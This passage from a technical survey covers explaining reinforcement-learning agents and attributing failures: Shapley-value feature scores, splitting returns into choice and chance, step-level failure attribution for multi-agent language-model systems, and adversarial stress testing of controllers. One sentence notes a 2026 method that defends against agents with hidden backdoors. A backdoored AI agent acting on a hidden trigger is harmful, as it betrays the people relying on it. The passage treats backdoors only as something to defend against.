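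Taxi, in which an agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, shows how easy it is to find a convincing explanation of this kind for a wrong ranking. The 2023 paper reported that in one state the taxi's vertical coordinate contributed much more to performance than its horizontal one. It explained that an agent without the vertical coordinate would be more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which loses an extra 10 points. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' scores. They say the explanation wasn't entirely wrong but covered only some combinations of features.

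### What hiding features in one state measures

A small grid used in both papers shows the effects of restricting the removal to one state. The agent starts at the bottom of either the left or the right column, with equal probability. The exit is three moves up the right column. A missing square blocks the way up from the left start, so an agent there must first step right. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, even if the agent bumps into an edge and stays where it is, and reaching the exit adds 10. The return from the left start is therefore 6.

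Only one in seven of the states the agent visits is the left start. If it knows neither coordinate there, it steps right with probability 1/7 and otherwise tries to go up. Its features stay hidden for as long as it remains in that square, so it needs seven attempts on average, and its return falls to 0. If it knows only that it is in the bottom row, it steps right with probability 1/3, and its return is 4. If it knows only that it is in the left column, it always steps right and gets 6. The outcome scores are

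$$\phi_{\text{column}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(6-0)+(6-4)\bigr] = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{row}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(4-0)+(6-6)\bigr] = 2.$$

At the right start, by contrast, knowing only the row does harm because it raises the probability of a useless step to the right from 1/7 to 1/3. This gives the row a score of −1/6.

The scores of 4 and 2 depend heavily on the repeated attempts. If the analyst hid the features for only one step, the agent would bump into the edge at most once before recovering. The expected returns would be 5.14 with neither coordinate, 5.33 with the row and 6 with the column. The column would then score 0.76 and the row 0.10, a ratio of eight to one rather than two to one. Hiding a feature "in one state" can therefore mean hiding it on every visit to that state or for a single step. A flying drone almost never returns to exactly the same state, so hiding a feature in one state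 amounts to hiding it for one step, and most outcome scores will be small if the controller can recover.

In this grid, the global scores from the 2023 paper, averaged over the states the agent visits, are 1.43 for the column coordinate and 0.64 for the row coordinate. A global score can capture a feature the agent needs continuously, but it doesn't show where the agent needed it.

As in the earlier rangefinder example, the scores also depend on which states the agent visits. At the left start, knowing the column is enough only because the agent never visits the square higher up in the left column, where the correct move is up. Suppose a third of runs began in that square. An agent that knew only that it was in the left column would then step right half the time. The outcome scores at the left start would become 4 for the column and 3 for the row, even though the policy, grid and rewards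 would be the same. An analyst who computes scores from test flights should therefore expect them to change when customers fly the drone from other places.

### Computing the scores

Explaining one state exactly requires an average over the matching states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ features. For Minesweeper, with 16 features and 175,000 states, that is up to 11.5 billion terms. Outcome scores take more computation because each subset defines an altered policy whose return the analyst must also estimate.

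Permutation sampling avoids going through all the subsets. The analyst draws a random order of the features and takes $C$ to be the features before $i$. They then draw one state $s'$ that matches $s$ on $C$ and $i$, and another, $s''$, that matches it on $C$ alone. After $M$ repetitions, the estimated behaviour score is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s'_m) - \pi(a \mid s''_m)\bigr].$$

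Each difference is between −1 and 1, so 10,000 independent repetitions give a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. For an outcome score, the analyst runs the agent twice from $s$, making it act as it would in a matching state whenever it is in $s$, and subtracts the returns. Beechey and colleagues outline this method without testing it. Its weakness is that matching states become scarce when $C$ is large. The analyst also has to start again for every new state and every change of policy.

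Beechey and Şimşek train networks to do this work in their November 2025 method, FastSVERL. The network described earlier, which predicts the policy's output from incomplete features, supplies the values $y_s(C)$. A second network receives a state and returns scores for all its features at once. It relies on another way of defining Shapley values, as the scores whose sums come closest to the changes in the target. Training minimises

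$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y_s(C) - y_s(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the probability of drawing a subset $C$ with $0 < |C| < n$ is proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

If the resulting scores don't add up to the full difference in the target, every feature receives an equal share of the remainder. For outcomes, another network estimates the return for any combination of state and hidden features, so the analyst doesn't have to evaluate each altered policy separately.

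In a small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek compared the networks' estimates with exact values. The mean squared errors were below 0.01 for all the networks they tested, including the one for outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large relative to the behaviour scores of 0.25 in the road-sign example. Errors also accumulated, since a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values. The errors were also low in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, where behaviour and prediction scores could still be calculated exactly.

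In experiments on grids with different numbers of dimensions, the number of training updates needed to reach a fixed accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features made little difference when the number of states was held fixed. In practice, adding features can still require many more updates, because each new dimension multiplies the number of states unless the grid's sides get shorter.

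Results were more hopeful on three much larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features and 43 million to 280 billion states. The number of updates needed for behaviour scores varied little across the three, at about 1.1 to 1.3 million for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, perhaps because a trained agent visits only a small part of such a game. Exact values could not be computed, so the experiment shows that training converges, but not that the scores are correct. The largest version allows a partial check, because its sixth row is always empty when the agent makes a guess, so it carries no information and should score zero. The row does appear neutral in the position that Beechey and Şimşek display.

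They also removed the need for the first network. The second network instead trains on the policy's output in one randomly chosen matching state per example, and the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour scores, which were about as accurate as those from training on exact values. It saved little time for outcomes, because most of the computation goes into estimating returns.

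The networks can also learn alongside an agent that is still training. When the agent improved quickly, their errors rose sharply with one or two network updates per agent update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. If the agent can't collect new experience, the networks can learn from old experience, giving more weight to actions that the current policy favours. In Mastermind, this reduced the errors, but they remained higher than with fresh data. The weights account for changes in which actions the agent takes in a state, but not for changes in how often it reaches that state.

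### Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

A behaviour score explains the probability of one action, and an outcome score explains the return from one state. Neither directly answers why the agent turned left *rather than right*. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose. Their target is the difference in value between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

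$$y(C) = Q_C(s,a^*) - Q_C(s,a).$$

A second version averages this difference over all actions. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's counterfactual score is its score for $a^*$ minus its score for $a$. The method therefore adds no information beyond the separate scores for each action, but it makes them easier to compare. In one of their grid worlds, the best move is always to the right, and they compare the values of the squares that different moves lead to. From the top-left corner, the square to the right has scores of 3.2 for its row and 7.8 for its column. Moving up leaves the agent in the corner, which has scores of 3.2 and 5.8. The difference is 0 for the row, because both squares are in the same row, and 2 for the column.

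The removal rule is a more serious difference from SVERL. Shi and colleagues train a new policy for each subset of features, so their scores may be weak evidence of how the original agent chose its actions.

Some of the reported scores also don't fit the definition. In one Taxi state, the passenger has arrived and the best action is to let them out. The scores for this action, measured against the average over all actions, are −1.3 and −0.4 for the taxi's coordinates, −0.02 for the passenger's location and 0.2 for the destination. Their total is about −1.5, but efficiency rules out a negative total, because the best action can't be worse than the average and Shi and colleagues set the target with no features to zero. Their conclusion that the destination was the crucial feature is plausible, but these scores are poor evidence for it.

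They also applied the method to a pendulum that a motor must swing upright. The motor's torque can take any value from −2 to 2, which they reduced to 11 fixed levels so that they could compare actions one by one. Beechey and colleagues treat continuous actions without such levels. They consider policies that draw each action from a normal distribution with a fixed variance around a mean $\mu(s)$, and they take the mean action as the target:

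$$y(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

They give no worked example, because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space. Averaging actions also causes a problem that averaging probabilities doesn't. Suppose a drone turns 30 degrees left when a stone is slightly to the right of its path and 30 degrees right when the stone is slightly to the left. Both positions are equally common, and either turn clears the stone. If the analyst hides the stone's position, the mean turn is zero, and the drone flies straight into the stone. The position then gets a high outcome score for preventing a crash, even though either turn the drone actually makes would have been safe. Permutation sampling avoids this if the drone copies a complete action from one matching state, because it then turns left or right.

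## Attributing an outcome to the agent's actions

SVERL's outcome scores measure how much a piece of information helped an agent in one state. After a drone crashes, engineers often want to know which of its own decisions caused the crash. The features are then the actions in the trajectory. Scoring them is difficult because the result also depended on chance, and because later actions might have made up for earlier ones.

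### Splitting a result into choice and chance

The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the expected return of the state in which the agent chose it:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

It is positive if the action is better than the policy's average choice in that state, and negative if it is worse. Advantages alone don't add up to the result of a run, and Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use a lottery to explain why. Two people pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. Every set of numbers had the same expected return, so the winner's choice has an advantage of zero, and the money came from the draw. Pan and Schölkopf therefore treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature", and give those moves an advantage too:

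$$B_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\bigr].$$

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, then $R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma B_t$. When these terms are discounted and added up over the run, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$G_1 = V^\pi(s_1) + \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl[A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma B_t\bigr].$$

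The return is the average return from the starting state, plus the effects of the agent's actions, plus the effects of chance.

Suppose a drone has to land in gusty weather, and the target is 1 for a safe landing and 0 for a crash. Its probability of landing safely is 0.80 before its first action, 0.78 before its second and 0.30 before its third, and then it crashes. At the second step, the policy descends with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. Descending leads to a safe landing 70% of the time and waiting does 90% of the time, so the weighted average is 0.78. In this run the drone descends at the second step, and its first and third actions are exactly as good as the policy's average.

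| Step | $V$ before the action | $Q$ of the action | $V$ afterwards | Due to the action | Due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | | −0.08 | −0.72 |

The probability of success fell by 0.48 over the second step, so someone reading the flight log would probably blame the descent. But the descent accounts for only 0.08 of the loss, and what happened after it, perhaps a gust, accounts for 0.40. (Deciding which gust did the damage requires scores for disturbances.)

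The advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, which can hide a consistent mistake. If the drone always descended at the second step, its value there would be 0.70 and the descent would have an advantage of zero. If a policy never varies, every action scores zero and the result is attributed entirely to chance. To find such mistakes, an engineer can compare the action with the best alternative instead. Descending is 0.20 worse than waiting, however often the drone does it, but these differences no longer add up to the result.

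The split is also an asymmetric Shapley value, as Frye and colleagues define it. Its features are the actions and nature's moves, added in the order they happened. An early error therefore receives little blame if, at the time, later steps were likely to repair it.

With a simulator, an analyst can estimate both parts by restarting many times from the second step, sometimes forcing the descent and sometimes letting the agent choose. Pan and Schölkopf's method requires only recorded runs. It fits $V$, $A$ and $B$ together so that the identity holds as closely as possible, while requiring $A$ to average to zero over the agent's choices and $B$ to average to zero over the environment's possible responses. They prove that the true functions are the only solution if the recordings cover every possible transition, even if a different policy produced the recordings. In practice, the constraint on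 $B$ requires a learned model of the environment. They designed the method for training agents and tested those agents' performance in simplified Atari games, so the experiments don't establish how accurate the split is for a single run.

### Decisive steps in a trained policy

Several older methods rank the steps of a run without separating choice from chance. The simplest takes only the action values and measures how much the choice matters in each state:

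$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For the car that follows road signs, the gap is 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir used this gap to select clips of Pac-Man agents, and the clips helped people judge how capable the agents were. The gap measures how much the choice of action matters, whichever action the agent takes, so a good choice and a bad one get the same score. The gap can also be large because of an action the agent would never take. For example, a drone flying beside a cliff has a large gap at every step because it could crash into the cliff.

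StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the steps at which the agent could act at random without affecting its reward. As *RICE* (2024) describes it, a second network receives the current state $s_t$ and outputs $m_t = 0$ or $1$. If $m_t = 0$, the agent acts as usual, and if $m_t = 1$, a random action replaces its choice. Training in the simulator minimises

$$\bigl|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)\bigr|,$$

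where $\eta$ is the expected total reward and $\bar\pi$ is the partly randomised policy. A network that never randomised anything would satisfy this objective perfectly, so the training also has to reward randomising. The steps at which the network still leaves the agent alone are the important ones. To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues randomised the highest-ranked steps and measured the change in reward, which was larger than for earlier methods. This test resembles the training objective, which gives StateMask an advantage, just as SARFA did better in insertion tests that used its own removal rule.

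The mask can also be arbitrary when steps are substitutes. Suppose a drone can avoid a wall by turning at either of two steps. The mask can randomise one turn as long as it keeps the other, so one step looks decisive and the other irrelevant.

EDGE, introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict an episode's final reward and identify the time steps that were important for it (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A recurrent network turns each step and each whole episode into a list of numbers, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on similarity, predicts the reward from these lists. Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on games including Pong, where changing the agent's actions at the selected steps affected the reward more than changing them at steps chosen by other explanation methods. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a similar model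 to defend against agents with hidden backdoors. This model adds a measure of similarity between steps to one between episodes.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains one network to predict the return from video frames and another to mask out as many frames as possible while preserving that prediction. Neither network needs the agent's actions as input. An accurate predictor can still rely on signs of an outcome rather than its causes. If drones switch on a warning light just before most crashes, the light predicts crashes very well, but switching it off wouldn't prevent them.

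*RUDDER* (2018) addressed a training problem, in which a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. A recurrent network called an LSTM reads the states and actions so far and predicts the return of the whole episode at every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}.$$

These rewards add up to the final prediction, and so approximately to the true return. In the experiments, agents trained this way did much better than those trained with other methods when rewards were delayed. The paper warns that prediction errors can create spurious rewards and that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. Researchers still use the method as a comparison, for example in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026).

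Faster learning doesn't show that the scores identify the right action. For the drone, a perfect predictor would give 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 after the three actions, and 0 after the crash. The third action would receive −0.40 even though its advantage is zero, because the gust's effect first appears in the state where the drone takes that action.

### Failed runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent that books travel or edits code may take dozens of steps before it fails, and often several agents share the work. Engineers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, in 2025. They defined the decisive error by a counterfactual. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would result from correcting the action at step $t$ and letting the system continue. The decisive step is

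$$t^* = \min\{t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Who&When run in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that contained everything needed. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The label is step 16 because it is defined as the earliest step where a correction would have been sufficient, although a recount at step 19 would also have given the right answer.

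The benchmark contains 184 failed runs. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of them, and a hand-designed team produced the other 58, which are generally longer. Human experts chose the labels by reading the logs. Zhang and colleagues then tested language models in three ways: giving them the whole log at once, giving them one step at a time until they reported an error, and repeatedly asking them which half of the run contained the error. The best approach named the right agent in about 54% of cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best results for the exact step were 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed one.

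### Errors that a later step could have repaired

Many agent systems include a verifier that checks the other agents' work. If one agent invents a fact and the verifier misses it, correcting either step would prevent the resulting failure. Who&When's definition attributes the failure to the invention because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) attributes it to the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the invented fact. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails.

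When chance plays a part, taking this rule literally can mean blaming an action that was as good as the policy's average. The drone still had a 30% chance of landing before its third action, so failure only became inevitable at that step, and the rule puts the blame there. Advantages instead divide the blame according to how much each step lowered the probability of success. If a verifier catches 90% of invented facts and the run otherwise succeeds, inventing a fact lowers that probability from about 1 to 0.9, and failing to catch it lowers it from 0.9 to 0. Most of the blame goes to the verifier, but the agent that invented the fact gets some too.

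TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that fixes software bugs. Its logs record the instructions and messages each agent received as well as its output, while Who&When's logs contain only the output. A model that could search the full record identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The inputs matter because an agent's wrong answer may be its own mistake or a reasonable response to bad information. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

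Errors early in a run can be particularly hard to locate. For Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs a fixed team, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible consequence until much later.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single decisive step. Three paid experts marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 logs, which took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted their decision to start by writing code.

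In and colleagues therefore asked each model for several diagnoses and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score is high only if the steps that most experts marked come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from hand-designed teams, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs from automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. They conclude that the low accuracies on Who&When came mainly from requiring a single answer.

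This conclusion is only partly convincing. A ranking earns credit for placing several plausible steps near the top, so its score can't be compared directly with accuracy for a single step. The experts may also have disagreed because some runs have several sufficient corrections, or because some experts were wrong, and only rerunning the corrected steps could distinguish the two.

### Current accuracy, and what guessing achieves

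Methods that read logs now score considerably higher on Who&When. DeFA (Deng and colleagues, October 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model found the step in only 17.9% when it read the whole log at once, so most of the gain came from the procedure rather than a better model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that accuracy under direct prompting didn't rise consistently with model size.

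Accuracy is higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew where the error was. DeFA found the step with the error in 80.3% of 300 text runs from the benchmark. But an inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that make its labels predictable.

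Naagarajan and Streif show that raw accuracy can be misleading. They studied agents that serve airline and shop customers in a simulation called τ-bench. On three sets of failures, always naming the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases. Most of these agents had stopped while the task could still be completed, so no action had caused the failure and the label marked where they stopped. Of 596 failures checked by replay, only 11.1% contained an action that made the goal unreachable. Among failures with such an action, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

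They recommend reporting how much more accurate a method is than the best rule that ignores the run's content. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 16% of the runs by automatically assembled teams, and always naming the last step is right in 12% of the runs by the hand-designed team. DeFA's accuracy of 52.7% over both sets is far above either rule's, so the step's position doesn't explain it. But this score only measures agreement with people who read the same logs.

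### Judging a log or rerunning it

An error logged in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a study in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. They argue that anyone who attributes a failure to a particular event should change that event and continue the run, or use a method validated against such experiments.

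TraceElephant allows a limited version of this. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The experiment's design may partly explain the small gain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the reruns covered only three further steps, and the labels still came from experts' judgments, so a rerun that proved the experts wrong would count as an error.

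Shah's Causal Agent Replay estimates each step's effect on the outcome without expert labels. It keeps every action before the step as recorded, lets the same agent choose again at that step, and continues the run many times. Suppose a support agent wrongly decides on a refund at step 2 in 30% of runs, whatever happened at step 1, and pays it at step 3. In a run that went wrong, choosing again at step 2 lowers the probability of a wrong refund from 1 to 0.3. Choosing again at step 1 has the same effect, although step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then also chooses again at step 2. Choosing again at step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore selects the last step at which choosing again has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example that is step 2, where the agent made the wrong decision.

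The rule works less well when the environment is random. If the analyst restarts the drone's flight at its third step, 30% of the reruns land safely, so the rule selects that step. Those landings come from different gusts rather than from better choices. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small synthetic models in which the cause was known.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several corrections to each step and gives the step a score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success. This can reveal several sufficient corrections, but a useless correction can also appear to work by chance. If an agent succeeds in 20% of reruns regardless of the correction, at least one of five corrections will appear to work 67% of the time.

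Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step and let the agent continue five times after a replacement action $a'$ and five times after its original action $a_t$. The difference in success rates estimates

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a') - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t),$$

where the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the drone, replacing the descent with waiting would score 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Both groups of reruns face the same kind of chance, so luck doesn't favour the correction on average.

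The 62 failures come from simulated office work for an online shop and average about 66 steps. Thirteen current models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between any two models was significant. The placebo, which repeated the agent's own action at a random step, led to success in 27.7% of reruns. Without it, those successes would have counted as repairs. For five failures, no model proposed an action that led to success.

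In one of these runs, an agent sent an incomplete email about late-delivery compensation. Nine models replaced that email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns. Three others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to one to three successes, compared with none for the placebo. The run could therefore be repaired at either step, and a benchmark that accepted only one correct step would have marked the other wrong. The remaining model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed in every rerun, although it succeeded in three of five placebo reruns.

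Canale and Soulis also compared repair with agreement. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43. A model can repair a failure without finding its original cause, though, because a late action can sometimes undo an early mistake.

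Rerunning an agent from a snapshot can mislead if the snapshot doesn't restore the full state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and used a fixed sequence of actions so that no language model could add variation. When copies restored from the same snapshot started with the original run's random seed, they agreed with each other in every state. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. Without a fixed seed, the copies also differed from each other, in 17 states at the 5% failure rate and 22 at the 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all 24 states even before this fix, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed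 the problem.

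## Attributing a failure to disturbances

An agent can act as well as it usually does and still crash. In the landing example, the crash was mostly due to chance rather than to the drone's actions. Engineers then want to know which gusts, sensor errors or movements of other vehicles caused the crash. Most of this work is done in simulation, where a tester controls every disturbance and can repeat a flight with one changed.

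### A run as a function of its disturbances

Safety testers often treat the agent as a black box, which they can run but not inspect. If the disturbances alone determine how a run goes, as Corso and colleagues assume, failure is a function of them:

$$F(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the run fails},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, based on expert knowledge or recorded data, gives the likelihood of each disturbance. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three goals for a tester: to find any disturbances that cause a failure, to find the most likely ones, or to estimate how likely failure is overall. Attribution begins once the tester has a failed run to explain.

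Suppose a drone flies down a corridor and crashes if it drifts more than 1.05 metres to the right of the centre line. Its position is $s_t$, and it starts at 0. At each step, the sensor adds an error $v_t$, the controller steers back by half of the observed distance, and the wind pushes the drone by $w_t$:

$$o_t = s_t + v_t, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,o_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t.$$

In the run to be explained, the drone crashes after three steps:

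| Step | Position | Sensor error | Observed position | Action | Wind | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At step 2, the drone is already 0.4 metres off centre, but its sensor reports 0 and it doesn't correct. At step 3, it corrects by half as much as it would with an accurate sensor. Substituting each step into the next gives the final position in terms of the disturbances:

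$$s_4 = \tfrac14 w_1 + \tfrac12 w_2 + w_3 - \tfrac18 v_1 - \tfrac14 v_2 - \tfrac12 v_3.$$

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A tester who may choose any disturbances can almost always cause a crash. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, leaving no time to react. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure:

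$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\ \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x_1,\ldots,x_T) = 1.$$

They train a second agent, an adversary, to choose the disturbances, while the system under test stays as it is. The adversary's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure},\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one},\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

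The constant $R_E$ rewards every failure equally. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, for example by the drone's smallest distance from the wall, and guides the search before the adversary has found any failure. The logarithms add up over the run, so maximising their sum also maximises the product of the probabilities.

The failure reward has to be large enough for this to work. If the most likely safe run is a million times as probable as the most likely failure, their log-likelihoods differ by 13.8. The safe run then gives the adversary a higher total reward unless $R_E + d$ is greater than 13.8.

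Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They received the system as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could neither see the state nor set the disturbances directly. The adversary chose a random seed for each step, and the simulator used that seed to draw the disturbance. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the list can represent the hidden state.

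The adversary explores these lists with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial runs. At each branching point, it picks the seed $i$ with the highest value of

$$q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},$$

where $q_i$ is the average total reward from that seed onwards, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and $n$ is the number of times it has reached the branching point. The square root favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. Since there are far too many seeds to try them all, the search adds a new one only when the number already tried at that point is below $k n^\alpha$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Once a run leaves the tree, random seeds complete it. The search keeps the best run it has seen.

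Lee and colleagues used this method to find near mid-air collisions among two or three simulated aircraft and reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X. They also built a differential version that looks for disturbances under which a new system fails but an older one doesn't. It runs two simulators in parallel and rewards the adversary for a difference in their outcomes.

Seeds are less convenient for attribution than recorded disturbances. To test the effect of removing one gust, an analyst has to keep every other disturbance at its recorded value. If the probabilities of the disturbances depend on the state, the same seed can produce a different later gust because removing the first one changed the drone's position. The simulator therefore needs to record the disturbances themselves and accept them as inputs in a rerun.

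We can calculate the corridor drone's most likely failure if we assume that all the winds and sensor errors are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A run is then more likely the smaller the sum of its squared disturbances. Among runs that reach the limit, the sum is smallest when each disturbance is proportional to its effect on the final position. This gives winds of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64, and sensor errors of −0.08, −0.16 and −0.32. Together they move the drone exactly 1.05 metres, so the slightest increase causes a crash. Their squares add up to 0.672, compared with 1 in the recorded run, so this failure is about 2.8 times as likely.

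### Which disturbances mattered

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers explainability as part of validating safety-critical systems. A Stanford lecture on the subject, as described in Summify's *Stanford AA228V I Validation of Safety Critical Systems I Explainability*, uses the example of a cart that fails to balance a pole because of random noise. To find which noise mattered, the lecturer first leaves out one term at a time and then uses Shapley values.

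The corridor drone is simple enough that we can compare these scores with a sensitivity analysis, which uses the slope of the final position with respect to each disturbance. As in the opening example, we replace a removed wind with still air and a removed sensor error with an accurate reading. The table uses closed-loop reruns.

| Disturbance | Value | Slope of final position | Contribution to final position | Leave-one-out, crash or not | Shapley, crash or not |
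|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wind 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Wind 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Error 1 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error 2 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Error 3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

Each disturbance's contribution to the final position is its slope multiplied by its value. This is both its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value, because the final position is a weighted sum, so removing a disturbance has the same effect whichever others are present. Error 1 has a nonzero slope because a wrong reading at step 1 would have moved the drone, but it contributes nothing because the reading was accurate.

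Winds 1 and 2 were equally strong, but wind 2 contributed twice as much. The controller halves any displacement at each later step, and it had two steps to correct wind 1 but only one for wind 2. Wind 3 arrived too late for any correction, so its full 0.6 metres remained. The sensor errors were negative but contributed positive amounts, because readings that were too low made the drone steer back too little.

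Wind 3 contributed three times as much as wind 2 to the final position, yet they have the same Shapley value for the crash. The drone ended up 0.15 metres past the limit, so removing any contribution larger than that prevents the crash, whether it is 0.2 metres or 0.6. Wind 2, wind 3 and error 3 are therefore each essential to the crash. Wind 1 and error 2 contributed only 0.1 metres each, so the drone still crashes if one of them is removed, but not if both are.

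Wind 1 therefore completes the crash only if it comes after the three essential disturbances and before error 2. Error 1 has no effect, so it can be left out. The other five disturbances have 120 possible orders, and wind 1 completes the crash in 6 of them, which gives it a score of 0.05. Error 2 gets the same score by the same argument, and the three essential disturbances share the remaining 0.9 equally.

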